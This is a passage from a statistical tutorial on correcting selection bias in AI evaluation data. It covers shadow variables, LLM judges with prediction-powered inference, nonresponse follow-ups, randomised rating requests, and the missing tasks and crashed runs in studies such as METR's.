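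In simulations that met both conditions, the new formula had an error of at most 0.01 with 2,000 or more cases. In three simulated settings that broke the second condition, it estimated the baseline average less accurately than the MAR estimator did. With 1,000 cases, its errors ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the MAR estimator, and its 95% intervals contained the true average in at most 4% of runs.

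Neither formula helps when the outcome affects its own chance of being recorded, as it does in the running example. Mathur and colleagues call this case "in a sense, hopeless" without further assumptions.

### If satisfaction drives the ratings

Wang and colleagues' second theorem covers this case by treating M as a shadow variable, meaning a variable related to the outcome that has no link to being rated once the outcome and covariates are known. Earlier work on shadow variables generally required complete records of them. The second theorem drops the third assumption and adds two others:

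4. In the primary dataset, M is unrelated to the chance of a record among cases with the same X and Y. M is also related to Y among recorded cases with the same X.
5. The relationship between M and Y is rich enough to give a unique answer, a condition called completeness.

For the chatbot, assumption 4 means that the judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones whether or not anyone rated them. Each rated good interaction can then stand for some number of unrated good ones, w, with the same mix of verdicts. Each rated bad interaction stands for v unrated bad ones. The unrated column gives two equations:

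216w + 90v = 7,494

24w + 210v = 1,966

Multiplying the second equation by 9 and subtracting the first leaves 1,800v = 10,200, so v is 5.67 and w is 32.33. A good interaction therefore has a 1/33.33 = 3% chance of being rated, and a bad one has a 1/6.67 = 15% chance. There are 240 × 32.33 = 7,760 unrated good interactions, which brings the share of good interactions to 80%. The evaluator has now recovered all three unknowns of the selection model without guessing κ.

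Wang and colleagues state the same equations in terms of the odds ratio. Let t(Y) be the share of unrated interactions with outcome Y divided by the share of rated ones with that outcome. Then, for each verdict M and each X,

E[t(Y)|R=1, M, X] = p(M|R=0, X) / p(M|R=1, X)

Among rated interactions that the judge approves, 70.6% are good, so the left side is 0.706 × t(good) + 0.294 × t(bad). The judge approves 79.2% of unrated answers and 56.7% of rated ones, so the right side is 0.792 / 0.567 = 1.40. The equation for rejected answers is similar, and solving the two together gives t(good) = 1.85 and t(bad) = 0.32. Dividing t(good) by t(bad) gives the unrated-to-rated odds ratio, 5.7.

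Completeness guarantees that only one function t solves these equations. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and a yes-or-no judge, it holds as long as the judge approves good and bad answers at different rates. With five-star ratings, a yes-or-no judge would give only two equations for five unknowns, so the evaluator would need a judge with at least five grades. For a continuous outcome, the sum becomes an integral, and solving the equations can greatly magnify small errors in the data.

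A judge that barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones satisfies completeness, but the resulting estimate is too imprecise to be useful. The share of unrated interactions that are good is (79.2% − 30%)/(90% − 30%), or 82%, so any error in the numerator is divided by the gap between the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers. With a gap of 60 points, sampling error gives the estimate a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If the judge approved 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones, the margin would be about 50 points.

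The same division magnifies a mismatch between the datasets. If the judge approved 82% of the consenting users' answers instead of 78%, the estimate would rise to 87%.

### When a judge is not a shadow variable

With a judge, assumption 4 is the hardest to defend. Obviously broken answers probably attract more thumbs-down ratings than answers with subtle errors, and they are also easier for a judge to reject. The judge would then wrongly accept a larger share of the unrated bad answers than of the rated ones.

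Suppose it approves 50% of unrated bad answers but still 30% of rated ones. The unrated column then has 7,834 approvals and 1,626 rejections. Solving the two equations now gives response rates of 2.8% and 20.9%, and the estimate rises from 80% to 86%. The equations still have a sensible solution, so the evaluator has no sign that anything is wrong.

The error can also go the other way. An irritable user may dislike a good answer and be quick to click thumbs-down. The judge would then approve a larger share of the rated bad interactions than of the unrated ones. If it approved 30% of rated bad answers but only 20% of unrated ones, the estimate would be 77%.

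Recording more about each interaction can help, because the assumption has to hold only among interactions with the same covariates and outcome. A covariate for the type of failure would be ideal, but most logs include the type only for rated interactions, if at all. A judge that scores something users don't notice might be a better shadow variable than one built to mimic users, but only if its score still predicts satisfaction.

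Nguyen, Nabi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-separated and self-connected models for mediator and outcome missingness in mediation analysis*, distinguish shadow variables from the opposite type, which is linked to missingness but not to the outcome, like the random rating buttons discussed earlier. They focus on studies of how a treatment works, such as a study of an American job-training programme in which people with no earnings may have been less willing to report their earnings. They also extend shadow-variable theory to some cases in which the shadow variable is partly missing.

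Many of the models they examine have testable implications, and so does the judge example. The judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, so under the shadow assumption its approval rate among unrated answers must lie between 30% and 90%. If it approved 95% of them, the equations would require a negative number of bad answers, and the evaluator could reject the assumption. The observed rate of 79.2% passes this test, but so would any other rate in that 60-point range.

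The evaluator also can't use the counts to choose between the two theorems. The counts contain five free frequencies, and each theorem's model has five parameters, three for the joint distribution of satisfaction and verdicts and two for the response rates. Both models fit the counts perfectly, one with 57% good interactions and the other with 80%. The evaluator has to decide, from knowledge of the product, whether users' likelihood of responding depends on something the judge's verdict captures or on their own satisfaction.

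### The method's record in simulations and hospital data

With many covariates or a continuous outcome, Wang and colleagues use inverse-probability weighting. They assume a formula for the chance that a case is recorded and choose its parameters so that the weighted primary records match the distribution of M predicted from the auxiliary data. In the judge example, weights of 33.3 for each thumbs-up and 6.7 for each thumbs-down give the required totals of 10,000 interactions and 7,800 approvals.

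The simulations compared this estimator with one that assumes MAR, using 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. The table shows the average error with 2,000 cases in total. In the settings marked "wrong", the fitted response formula left out a squared term.

| What affects the chance of a record | Response formula | True average | Error under MAR | Error with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Right | 1.80 | 0.27 | −0.002 |
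| M | Wrong | 1.80 | −0.54 | −0.017 |
| Y | Right | −0.66 | 0.36 | 0.015 |
| Y | Wrong | −0.62 | 0.20 | 0.084 |

Fusion did better in every setting. When Y affected the chance of a record and the formula was wrong, the error was about 0.08 with both 500 and 2,000 cases, so more data didn't remove it. The simulations favor the method in two ways. They all satisfy the assumptions about how the datasets relate to each other, so they don't show what happens when M has a different distribution in the two populations. Also, only 20% to 50% of the primary outcomes were missing, compared with 94.6% in the chatbot's log.

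The COVID-19 application has no true value to compare the estimates with. About 70% of the March 2020 records lacked hospitalisation status. In the March 2023 records, 46% lacked it, and Wang and colleagues assumed these values were missing at random (MAR).

| Assumption about missing records | Estimated share in hospital | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | 75.3% | 74.8% to 75.9% |
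| Missing at random given county | 73.4% | 72.8% to 74.0% |
| Depends on race, not on hospitalisation | 74.0% | 71.9% to 75.7% |
| Depends on hospitalisation, not on race | 78.4% | 75.6% to 80.7% |

The two fusion estimates fall on opposite sides of the figure from recorded cases alone. Wang and colleagues say it is hard to determine which cause is right, and they report both estimates. Both may be wrong, since a hospital under strain could have kept worse records for some racial groups and also for patients it sent home.

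Assumption 2 is also doubtful, because it requires confirmed cases in each county to have had the same racial mix in March 2020 as in March 2023, although access to tests changed a great deal between those dates. The method also treats race and hospitalisation as either both recorded or both missing. Filtering the March 2020 records to fit this reduced them from 125,737 to 78,119, and the patients removed may have differed from the rest. The four estimates are only five points apart, while worst-case bounds would run from roughly 23% to 93%, so the estimates' agreement is reassuring only to someone who already accepts one of the sets of assumptions.

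### Adding a known total

Sometimes the second source is a single trustworthy number, such as a satisfaction rate from a properly sampled survey of one group of users, which gives that group's average directly. *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (Guan, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a number to correct a large biased survey so that it can provide estimates for smaller or different groups.

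They let the chance of a response vary in any way with the covariates, but restrict how it varies with the outcome. Among people with the same covariates, the logarithm of the response probability may differ only by a linear function of chosen features of the outcome and covariates. In the simplest version, with a yes-or-no outcome, κ is the same for everyone, so the known total determines it.

In the running example, suppose the operator knows from a separate survey that 80% of coding interactions are good. Coding received 96 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, so κ must be (0.8/0.2) × (120/96), or 5. Applying this κ to the two topics the survey didn't cover gives 90% for writing and 60% for factual questions, which are the true figures in the example.

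This depends on κ being the same across topics. If users were only twice as likely to rate a factual answer when it was bad as when it was good, the same ratings would mean that 37.5% of factual answers were good, rather than the estimated 60%.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on Household Pulse Survey data for which every state has official figures. They gave it the survey responses and one official average for 23 eastern states, then compared its estimates with the official figure for each state. The table shows the average error in percentage points, weighted by population.

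| Source of the state estimates | COVID-19 vaccination | Medicaid enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Survey alone, reweighted by covariates | 15 | 13 |
| Eastern average applied to every state | 6 | 4 |
| Both, without a response model | 9 | 8 |
| Both, with a constant κ | 3 | 3 |

The survey overstated vaccination and understated enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A single κ for each measure and period corrected most of each error. For food assistance, the survey alone was off by no more than about one point, and fusion did not make the estimate worse.

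The third row shows how much of the gain comes from the assumption about κ. Without a response model, the method selects the population closest to the survey among those that match the known average. This changes the estimates only for the eastern states and leaves the survey's bias elsewhere unchanged.

More flexible response models, such as one that lets κ differ between groups, can leave many populations that fit both sources. Guan and colleagues then choose the population that is statistically hardest to distinguish from the survey, to preserve the differences the survey found between groups. Their confidence intervals describe sampling error around that choice and don't cover the other populations that fit. The state tests didn't require this choice, because one κ and one known average allow only one solution.

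These results are the best evidence in this section that response behaviour can carry over between groups, because the researchers could check every state. But they come from one survey, with the same questions and invitation everywhere. A chatbot's topics may attract different users, and a thumbs-down for a broken program may mean something different from one for a dull poem. An operator with trustworthy averages for two topics could calculate κ from each and check whether the two values agree before applying κ to a third topic.

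### Two datasets that allow only a range

Some questions concern two outcomes that no dataset records together. For example, economists who want to relate household spending to housing wealth have one American survey that measures spending and another that measures wealth, but the surveys cover different households. Jiang and Janson (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning*, study what researchers can learn from two datasets that share only covariates, such as age and education.

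With a single shared covariate X, the correlation between spending Z and wealth Y must lie within

ρ(Y,X) ρ(Z,X) ± √[(1 − ρ(Y,X)²)(1 − ρ(Z,X)²)]

If X has a correlation of 0.9 with both spending and wealth, their correlation with each other is between 0.62 and 1. If X's correlation with both is 0.5, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.5 to 1. Larger surveys wouldn't narrow either range.

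An evaluator faces the same problem when estimating how often users are satisfied with wrong answers. Suppose one dataset records users' satisfaction with a chatbot's answers, and a second records experts' judgments of whether a different set of the chatbot's answers is correct. Both datasets also record the topic.

| Topic | Share of traffic | Satisfied | Correct | Satisfied with a wrong answer |
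|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 40% | 90% | 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Coding | 40% | 80% | 90% | 0% to 10% |
| Factual questions | 20% | 60% | 30% | 30% to 60% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 80% | 6% to 18% |

For factual questions, 60% of users are satisfied and 70% of answers are wrong, so in at least 30% of cases the user must be satisfied with a wrong answer. Without the topics, the evaluator would know only that the overall figure is between 0% and 20%. The shared covariate narrows this range and shows that some users are satisfied with wrong answers. To get a single figure, the evaluator would also need either some interactions with both labels or an assumption, such as that satisfaction and correctness are independent within each topic.

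For yes-or-no outcomes, these ranges take only simple arithmetic. For continuous ones, the exact limits depend on the full distribution of each outcome at every value of the covariates, which is hard to estimate. Jiang and Janson replace them with slightly wider limits that depend only on averages and variances, which ordinary machine-learning methods can estimate. The average of Y × Z must lie within

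E[m(Y|X) m(Z|X)] ± E[√(v(Y|X) v(Z|X))]

where m is the average and v the variance given the covariates. The limits are exact when the two outcomes have the same shape given X, apart from their centre and spread, as two normal distributions do. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the resulting 95% intervals covered the whole range of possible values about as often as they should, falling short by at most a couple of percentage points.

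This kind of fusion can't repair a biased feedback channel. Jiang and Janson assume that, given the covariates, which dataset a case belongs to is unrelated to both outcomes. The table uses the true satisfaction figures. Raw thumbs ratings would put satisfaction at 64%, 44% and 23% in the three topics, and the same arithmetic would limit satisfaction with wrong answers to between 0% and 11%. The evaluator would then wrongly rule out a true figure of 15%. The evaluator therefore has to correct for selection before combining the datasets, or widen the range to cover every κ they consider plausible.

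## Collecting labels that replace an assumption

An evaluator who can't settle on a plausible range for κ can collect labels for some of the unrated interactions. New labels can come from the users themselves, from paid graders, or from an interface change that brings in more ratings.

### A random sample of the unrated interactions

A follow-up sample directly estimates the pattern-mixture model's missing number, the share of unrated interactions that were good. Suppose the operator of the example chatbot draws 200 unrated interactions at random, contacts the users, and learns that 164 of them (82%) were satisfied. The overall share is then

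0.024 + 0.946 × 0.82 = 80%

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.946 × √(0.82 × 0.18/200), or 5 percentage points. This calculation requires no assumption about κ, but the sample has to be random, so it can't consist of conversations that the support team flagged as interesting.

The follow-up also lets us estimate κ for this log, because the share of good interactions and the two thumb counts together determine κ.

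| Labels | Estimate if 82% are good | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% ± 10 points | 2.9 to 11 |
| 200 | 80% ± 5 points | 3.7 to 7.1 |
| 800 | 80% ± 2.4 points | 4.3 to 5.9 |
| 3,200 | 80% ± 1 point | 4.7 to 5.3 |

Quadrupling the number of labels halves the margin. The margin in the last row is slightly smaller than that because 3,200 labels cover a third of the unrated interactions, which leaves less to estimate. In a log of 10 million interactions with the same response rates, 200 labels would still give a margin of 5 points, and 3,200 would give 1.3. The cost of a follow-up therefore depends on the precision the operator wants and hardly at all on the amount of traffic.

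The thumbs ratings add little once these labels exist. If the operator discarded all 540 ratings and labelled 200 interactions drawn at random from the whole log, the margin would be 5.5 points instead of 5, so the ratings reduce the margin about as much as 40 more random labels would.

More detailed questions take more labels to answer. Comparing two models with 200 labels each gives a margin of about 7 points on the difference. An operator who wants separate figures for writing, coding and factual questions needs a sample for each. With 200 labels per category, the margin would be about 4 points for writing and 6 for factual questions, where the outcomes vary more.

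### Survey follow-ups and the people who still don't answer

Survey statisticians have done this since *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1946), which proposed mailing out questionnaires and then interviewing a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. Each interview counts for several non-respondents, just as each of the 200 labels above stands for about 47 unrated interactions. *Multiple Imputation in Mixture Models for Nonignorable Nonresponse with Follow-ups* (Glynn, Laird and Rubin, 1993) brought follow-ups into the pattern-mixture framework and used multiple imputation to fill in the outcomes that were still missing.

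Large surveys still use the design. It appeals to survey organisations because they can concentrate their money on a subsample and pursue those people intensively, as Smith (2006) explains in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*. More recently, two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample, as Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024) describe in *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys*.

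The original estimator is unbiased only if everyone in the follow-up answers. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, call this a strong assumption that is unrealistic today. Their adjusted version gives extra weight to the people who do answer and assumes they resemble those who don't, so it again relies on MAR, but for a smaller group.

Suppose the chatbot's operator writes to 400 users who left no rating, 328 of them satisfied and 72 not. If 40% of the satisfied users and 80% of the others reply, the operator receives 131 good reports and 58 bad ones. Only 69% of the replies are good, so the overall estimate is 68% instead of 80%, which is still much better than the raw 44%. If the operator assumes nothing about the 211 users who stayed silent, the share of good interactions could be anywhere between 33% and 83%, before allowing for sampling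 error. The width of that range is the unrated share times the follow-up's nonresponse rate, so a 90% response rate would shrink it to 9.5 points.

Response rates that high are possible but take effort. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey that 27% of people answered in one state and 39% in another. The researchers then drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from over 90%. For a chatbot, the short questionnaire could be a single question.

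With a fixed budget, following up persistently with a few people is better than contacting many people once. In simulations based on real business surveys, Neusy and colleagues found that bias and error were lowest when the follow-up sample was about the smallest that would use up the budget. They also advise closing the first round before drawing the follow-up sample, because late replies are hard to include without more assumptions. A chatbot operator should likewise set a date after which new thumbs ratings on old conversations don't count.

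### Many automatic scores, corrected by a few human labels

Contacting users is slow, whereas a language model can judge every interaction in the log overnight. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two sources. The operator scores all interactions automatically, obtains human labels for a random sample (an anchor set), and uses the sample to correct the judge's average error:

estimate = average judge score, all interactions + average of (human label − judge score), anchor set

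The judge in the running example approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, which comes to 78% of the log. A typical anchor set of 200 interactions from the whole log would contain:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 144 | 16 |
| Bad | 12 | 28 |

The judge wrongly rejects 16 answers and wrongly approves 12, so the correction is +4/200, or 2 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 78% to 80%.

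Even a 2-point correction is worth making, because the judge's error depends on the model it is judging. If the chatbot improved until 90% of its answers were good, the same judge would approve 84% of all its answers. The operator would see an improvement of 6 points when the real one was 10.

Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that this formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ, which is close to 1 for an accurate judge and close to 0 for a useless one:

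estimate = average label in the anchor set + λ × (average judge score in the log − average judge score in the anchor set)

In the example, the best λ is about 0.56. With 200 labels, the margin of error is 5.5 points without the judge, 5.2 with the judge and the basic formula, and 4.5 with the judge and the tuned one. Using the judge with the tuned formula therefore reduces the margin of error about as much as adding 100 labels would. The correction also works without the shadow-variable assumption, because it allows the judge's accuracy to differ between rated and unrated answers.

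PPI depends on how the evaluator chose the labelled cases. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, require the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same population, which makes the labels MCAR. They also require that the judge was not trained on the labels used to correct it, because training on them would make its errors look too small and the interval too narrow.

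Thumbs ratings therefore can't serve as the anchor set. Of the 540 rated interactions, 44.4% were good and the judge approved 56.7%, so the basic formula would subtract 12.2 points and give 66%. The tuned version would give 57%, the same as assuming MAR given the judge's verdict. Song and colleagues made the chance of a label depend on the outcome in a dataset of house prices, and found that every version of PPI was biased, as was the plain average of the labelled cases.

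Reusing old labels raises a similar problem. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) train models with an AI judge corrected by human labels. They have to reweight those labels when a different model wrote the labeled responses. An operator who reuses last year's anchor set for this year's chatbot needs a comparable adjustment.

Comparing models requires a separate anchor set for each. Mozer shows that if an evaluator pools the labels and applies one correction to both groups, the correction cancels out of the difference. If the judge overrates one model by 5 points and underrates the other by 3, the comparison stays off by 8 points however many labels the evaluator pools.

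### How much a judge can save

The savings depend on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no labels and a simple random sample, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels. Scoring more interactions with the judge doesn't raise this limit.

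They then show that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the model succeeds at its task. A judge that is no better than the model it judges can therefore at most double the value of each label. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the limit is a factor of 2/ε. The example judge disagrees with users on 14% of interactions and the chatbot fails on 20%, so ε is 0.7 and the limit is about 2.9, compared with an actual gain of 1.5.

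Gains in practice were modest too. Dorner and colleagues found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yes-or-no judgements doubled the labels' value only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, using GPT-4 as a judge never doubled it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat. These judges are now old, but the limit depends on the judge's ability relative to that of the model it judges, so it applies equally to a new judge evaluating a new model.

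A judge that often agrees with humans doesn't necessarily save many labels. One that approved almost everything would agree with about 80% of the example chatbot's users and save almost no labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If wins were evenly split and errors symmetrical, that agreement rate would make each human label worth about 1.16 labels used without the judge.

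Evaluators can get much of the benefit by using the judge's scores to choose which interactions to label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted items into ten bins by score, labelled a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. They replayed this on three datasets of human preferences with two judges. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% larger. With the bins, the best possible linear PPI-type correction reduced the error by only a further 1% to 3.5%.

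The running example shows why the two uses overlap. Sampling 156 approved and 44 rejected answers guarantees that the anchor set has the same mix of verdicts as the log, while the tuned correction adjusts for an uneven mix afterward. With a yes-or-no judge, either method gives a margin of 4.5 points, and using both does not reduce it further.

Liu, Zou and colleagues also tried riskier designs. One gave more labels to the bins where the judge's scores indicated more uncertainty. Across 19 systems that answer questions with citations, its effect on the error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge's scores indicated that answers in the top bin were almost certainly supported by their sources, so the design cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, but people found that 23% of those answers were unsupported. Designs that used a pilot sample to choose later labels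 often lowered the error on these systems, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Most PPI methods for AI evaluation also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases get labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for rankings in which previous votes influence which models are compared, as on Arena.

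### Asking for ratings at random

An operator can also try to change who responds, for example by having the chatbot ask for a rating after a random half of its conversations. Like the random rating buttons discussed earlier, this request can satisfy the exclusion restriction if it changes neither users' satisfaction nor what they report.

What the operator learns depends on how the request works. The table gives the counts per 10,000 interactions.

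| Effect of the request | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 240 | 300 | 44% | 2.4% to 97% |
| Doubles every response rate | 480 | 600 | 44% | 4.8% to 94% |
| Multiplies the odds of responding by ten | 1,890 | 1,277 | 60% | 19% to 87% |

If the request multiplies every response rate by the same factor, the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up stays at 1.25. The bounds narrow slightly, but κ is as unknown as before.

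If a request for ratings multiplies the odds of responding by ten, the response rate rises from 3% to 24% for good interactions and from 15% to 64% for bad ones. The positive share of ratings then rises from 44% to 60%. This rise is evidence, which the original log could not have provided, against the assumption that ratings are missing completely at random (MCAR). Under MCAR, the request would bring in more ratings with the same positive share.

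The counts still don't determine a single answer. In *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) count six unknowns in this situation: the share of interactions with a request, the share of good ones, and four response rates. The data supply only five equations, so one more assumption is needed. They assume that the request multiplies the odds of responding by the same factor for good and bad interactions, which means that the request and the outcome do not interact on the logit scale.

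The evaluator can solve this model by trying different shares of good interactions and working out what the request must have done to each group:

| Assumed share good | Odds multiplier, good interactions | Odds multiplier, bad interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 85% | 9.8 | 22.9 |

The two multipliers are equal only at 80%. With 10,000 interactions in each half, the margin of error is about 3 points, smaller than with a 200-label follow-up.

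The estimate can be precise and still be wrong if the assumption fails. If the request multiplied the odds by ten for satisfied users and by five for dissatisfied ones, the method would give an estimate of 88%. If the multipliers were reversed, it would give 51%. Both estimates would be wrong, even though both fit the counts exactly.

Evidence suggests that people react differently to being asked to take part. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues randomised the payment for taking part in a survey about work and compared the results with official records for the whole population. Participants differed greatly from non-participants, even after adjustment for known characteristics. The random payments revealed this bias, but existing correction methods gave either ranges too wide to be useful or estimates far from the truth. Payments and reminder emails changed the mix of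 participants in opposite directions. A model that allowed for two separate hidden reasons for taking part came closer to the truth.

That finding also counts against a simpler method that needs no randomisation. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the differences between early and late respondents to extrapolate to people who never respond. A chatbot operator could do the same by comparing users who rate unprompted with those who rate only after a reminder. But if those who respond to reminders are a different kind of person from those who never rate, the extrapolation can shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

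### When the new label measures something else

Paid graders are easier to reach than users and answer every time, but they can't always tell whether the user was satisfied. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that about half of users' complaints were matters of personal preference. If graders missed half of the 1,700 bad unrated interactions for this reason, they would call 91% of the unrated interactions good, and the follow-up formula would give 88.5%.

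That figure would also mix users' satisfaction on the rated interactions with graders' opinions on the rest. An evaluator who relies on graders should either define Y as something graders can judge, such as correctness, and drop the thumbs ratings from the formula, or treat the graders as one more imperfect judge and correct their labels with a few answers from users. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to crowdworkers too, so labels from graders who are less reliable than the chatbot do little to reduce the number of labels needed from better sources.

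Asking users directly can change their answers, since some people will click whatever closes a pop-up fastest. If a tenth of the dissatisfied users who answered the request clicked thumbs-up to get rid of it, the no-interaction model's estimate would be 84% instead of 80%. A follow-up email a week later avoids the pop-up but relies on memory, and by then some users will have discovered that the code they liked doesn't run. A partial check is to send the same question to people who have already given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and see how often their two answers agree.

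### What to pay for first

The options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, are:

1. **A random request to rate.** It costs a change to the interface and some of the users' patience. It can reveal selection and narrows the bounds, but a single figure requires an assumption about how the request works.
2. **A judge on every interaction and 200 labels from graders.** This is the best buy when graders can assess the outcome, and the judge's scores should guide the sampling before anyone fits a correction.
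3. **Answers from 200 users who left no rating.** Payments and repeated contact make each label expensive, but this is the only option that measures the satisfaction of the people who stayed silent.

An evaluator measuring correctness can go straight to the graders. For satisfaction, it makes sense to start with the request and check whether the bounds already settle the decision. If the example chatbot had to satisfy users in 90% of interactions, it would fail, because the upper bound is 87%. If the requirement were 70%, the bounds of 19% and 87% would not settle the decision, and the operator would have to pay for the follow-up.

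## Properties of AI evaluation data that break both models

An evaluator can follow up an unrated interaction only if the dataset has a row for it, and the new label helps only if it measures what the evaluator wants to know about the system currently in use. Selection models and pattern-mixture models both assume these conditions hold, but AI evaluation data often violate them.

### Tasks that never entered the experiment

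METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had missing rows in its data when it measured whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. By February 2026, METR had data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of these developers had also taken part in an early 2025 study, which found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new data, AI changed task time by an estimated −18% for these ten (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 newcomers (interval −15% to +9%).

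The random draw makes the submitted tasks comparable, but it provides no information about the tasks developers held back. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

A withheld task has no row, so nobody knows what share of tasks entered the data. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers. A pattern-mixture model needs the share of tasks to weight the recorded and unrecorded groups. The table shows the average change in task time for newcomers under different guesses, assuming AI changes the time for submitted tasks by −4%.

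| Share of tasks withheld | AI cuts their time by 25% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6% | −9% | −13% |
| 20% | −8% | −13% | −21% |
| 40% | −12% | −22% | −38% |

A selection model can work better for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the formula for the share of good interactions uses κ and the two thumb counts but not the number of unrated interactions. The METR data have nothing comparable to κ. Each developer does a task only once, with or without AI, so we can't directly observe which tasks AI sped up most, even among those submitted.

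METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up for these developers. This is the same kind of assumption as a κ of at least 1, and it is plausible because developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. But METR warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. The bound would fail if developers mainly withheld tasks that they find tedious to do by hand and that AI speeds up less than the submitted ones. Sampling error also matters, because both intervals include a slowdown. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The argument supports a direction for the selection bias but gives little evidence of its size. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

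Tasks that developers submitted but didn't finish are easier to handle, because each has a row with a description and an assigned condition. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. Suppose each condition has 100 tasks. With AI, developers finish all of them, averaging 5 hours each. Without AI, they finish 90, also averaging 5 hours each, and abandon 10 that would have taken 20 hours each. The recorded times show no effect, but the true average without AI is 6.5 hours, so AI saves 23%. The evaluator can see which 10 tasks lack completion times and try different durations for them.

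One developer in METR's study finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Positivity fails for those tasks, so only a pattern-mixture model with assumed durations can include them.

The best remedy for withheld tasks is to record them in the dataset. Developers could log a one-line description of every task before deciding whether to submit it, and the researchers could offer them extra pay to do a small random sample of the tasks they withheld. METR is considering higher pay and shorter experiments, among other changes. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or without AI, but it expects that this would make developers even more selective about taking part.

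### Interactions with no chance of a rating

Some interactions in the dataset could never have received a rating. Suppose 500 of the example chatbot's 1,700 bad unrated interactions were crashes that showed an error page without rating buttons. Users then rated 300 of the 1,500 bad interactions with buttons, or 20%, so κ is 6.7 among interactions that could be rated. An operator who knows users' clicking habits would know this figure, not the 5 that also counts crashes. A selection model with a κ of 6.7 estimates that 84% of interactions were good, which is correct for the 9,500 interactions with buttons but too high for all 10,000.

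Positivity fails for crashed interactions, which have no rating buttons, and this is a bigger problem for the selection model than for the pattern-mixture model. If the log marks which interactions crashed, the pattern-mixture model can treat them as a third group, alongside rated interactions and unrated ones with buttons. If every crash counts as bad, the overall share of good interactions is 0.95 × 84.2% + 0.05 × 0%, or 80%.

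A refusal written by the model doesn't necessarily cause the same problem, because users can still rate it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. About 63,000 of these votes came from comparisons flagged in the log as containing a refusal, and their figures imply that roughly a quarter of those votes were "both are bad", compared with 17% overall. But if a filter blocks a request before any model answers, users may have nothing to vote on. The evaluator can't count every blocked request as a failure, because some deserved a refusal. If the operator keeps the text of blocked requests, graders can label a random sample.

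Runs crash often enough in tests of AI agents that evaluators need a written rule for handling them. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for comparing agents that use computers, excludes a comparison if one side has no record of its run or produced nothing because of an outage. It also excludes comparisons in which the person who set the task stopped one side early, which may remove runs that were going badly. It publishes the number of exclusions, so readers can calculate bounds on an agent's win rate. If an agent won 60% of 950 comparisons and outages removed another 50, its win rate over all 1,000 was between 57% and 62%. An evaluator who considers outages part of the product should count them as losses. Readers can do the same calculation for conversations removed before publication if the publisher reports how many there were.

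A metric can also be undefined for some interactions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a measure of how quickly AI agents recovered from failed commands. Sessions without a failure had no score, so an agent got no credit for avoiding failures. Suppose one agent fails in 10 of 100 sessions and recovers in 8 of them, while another fails in 50 of 100 and recovers in 45. The second has the better recovery rate, 90% against 80%, but leaves 5 sessions with unresolved failures rather than 2. In October 2026 Arena switched to counting failures per command, which gives every session that uses commands a score.

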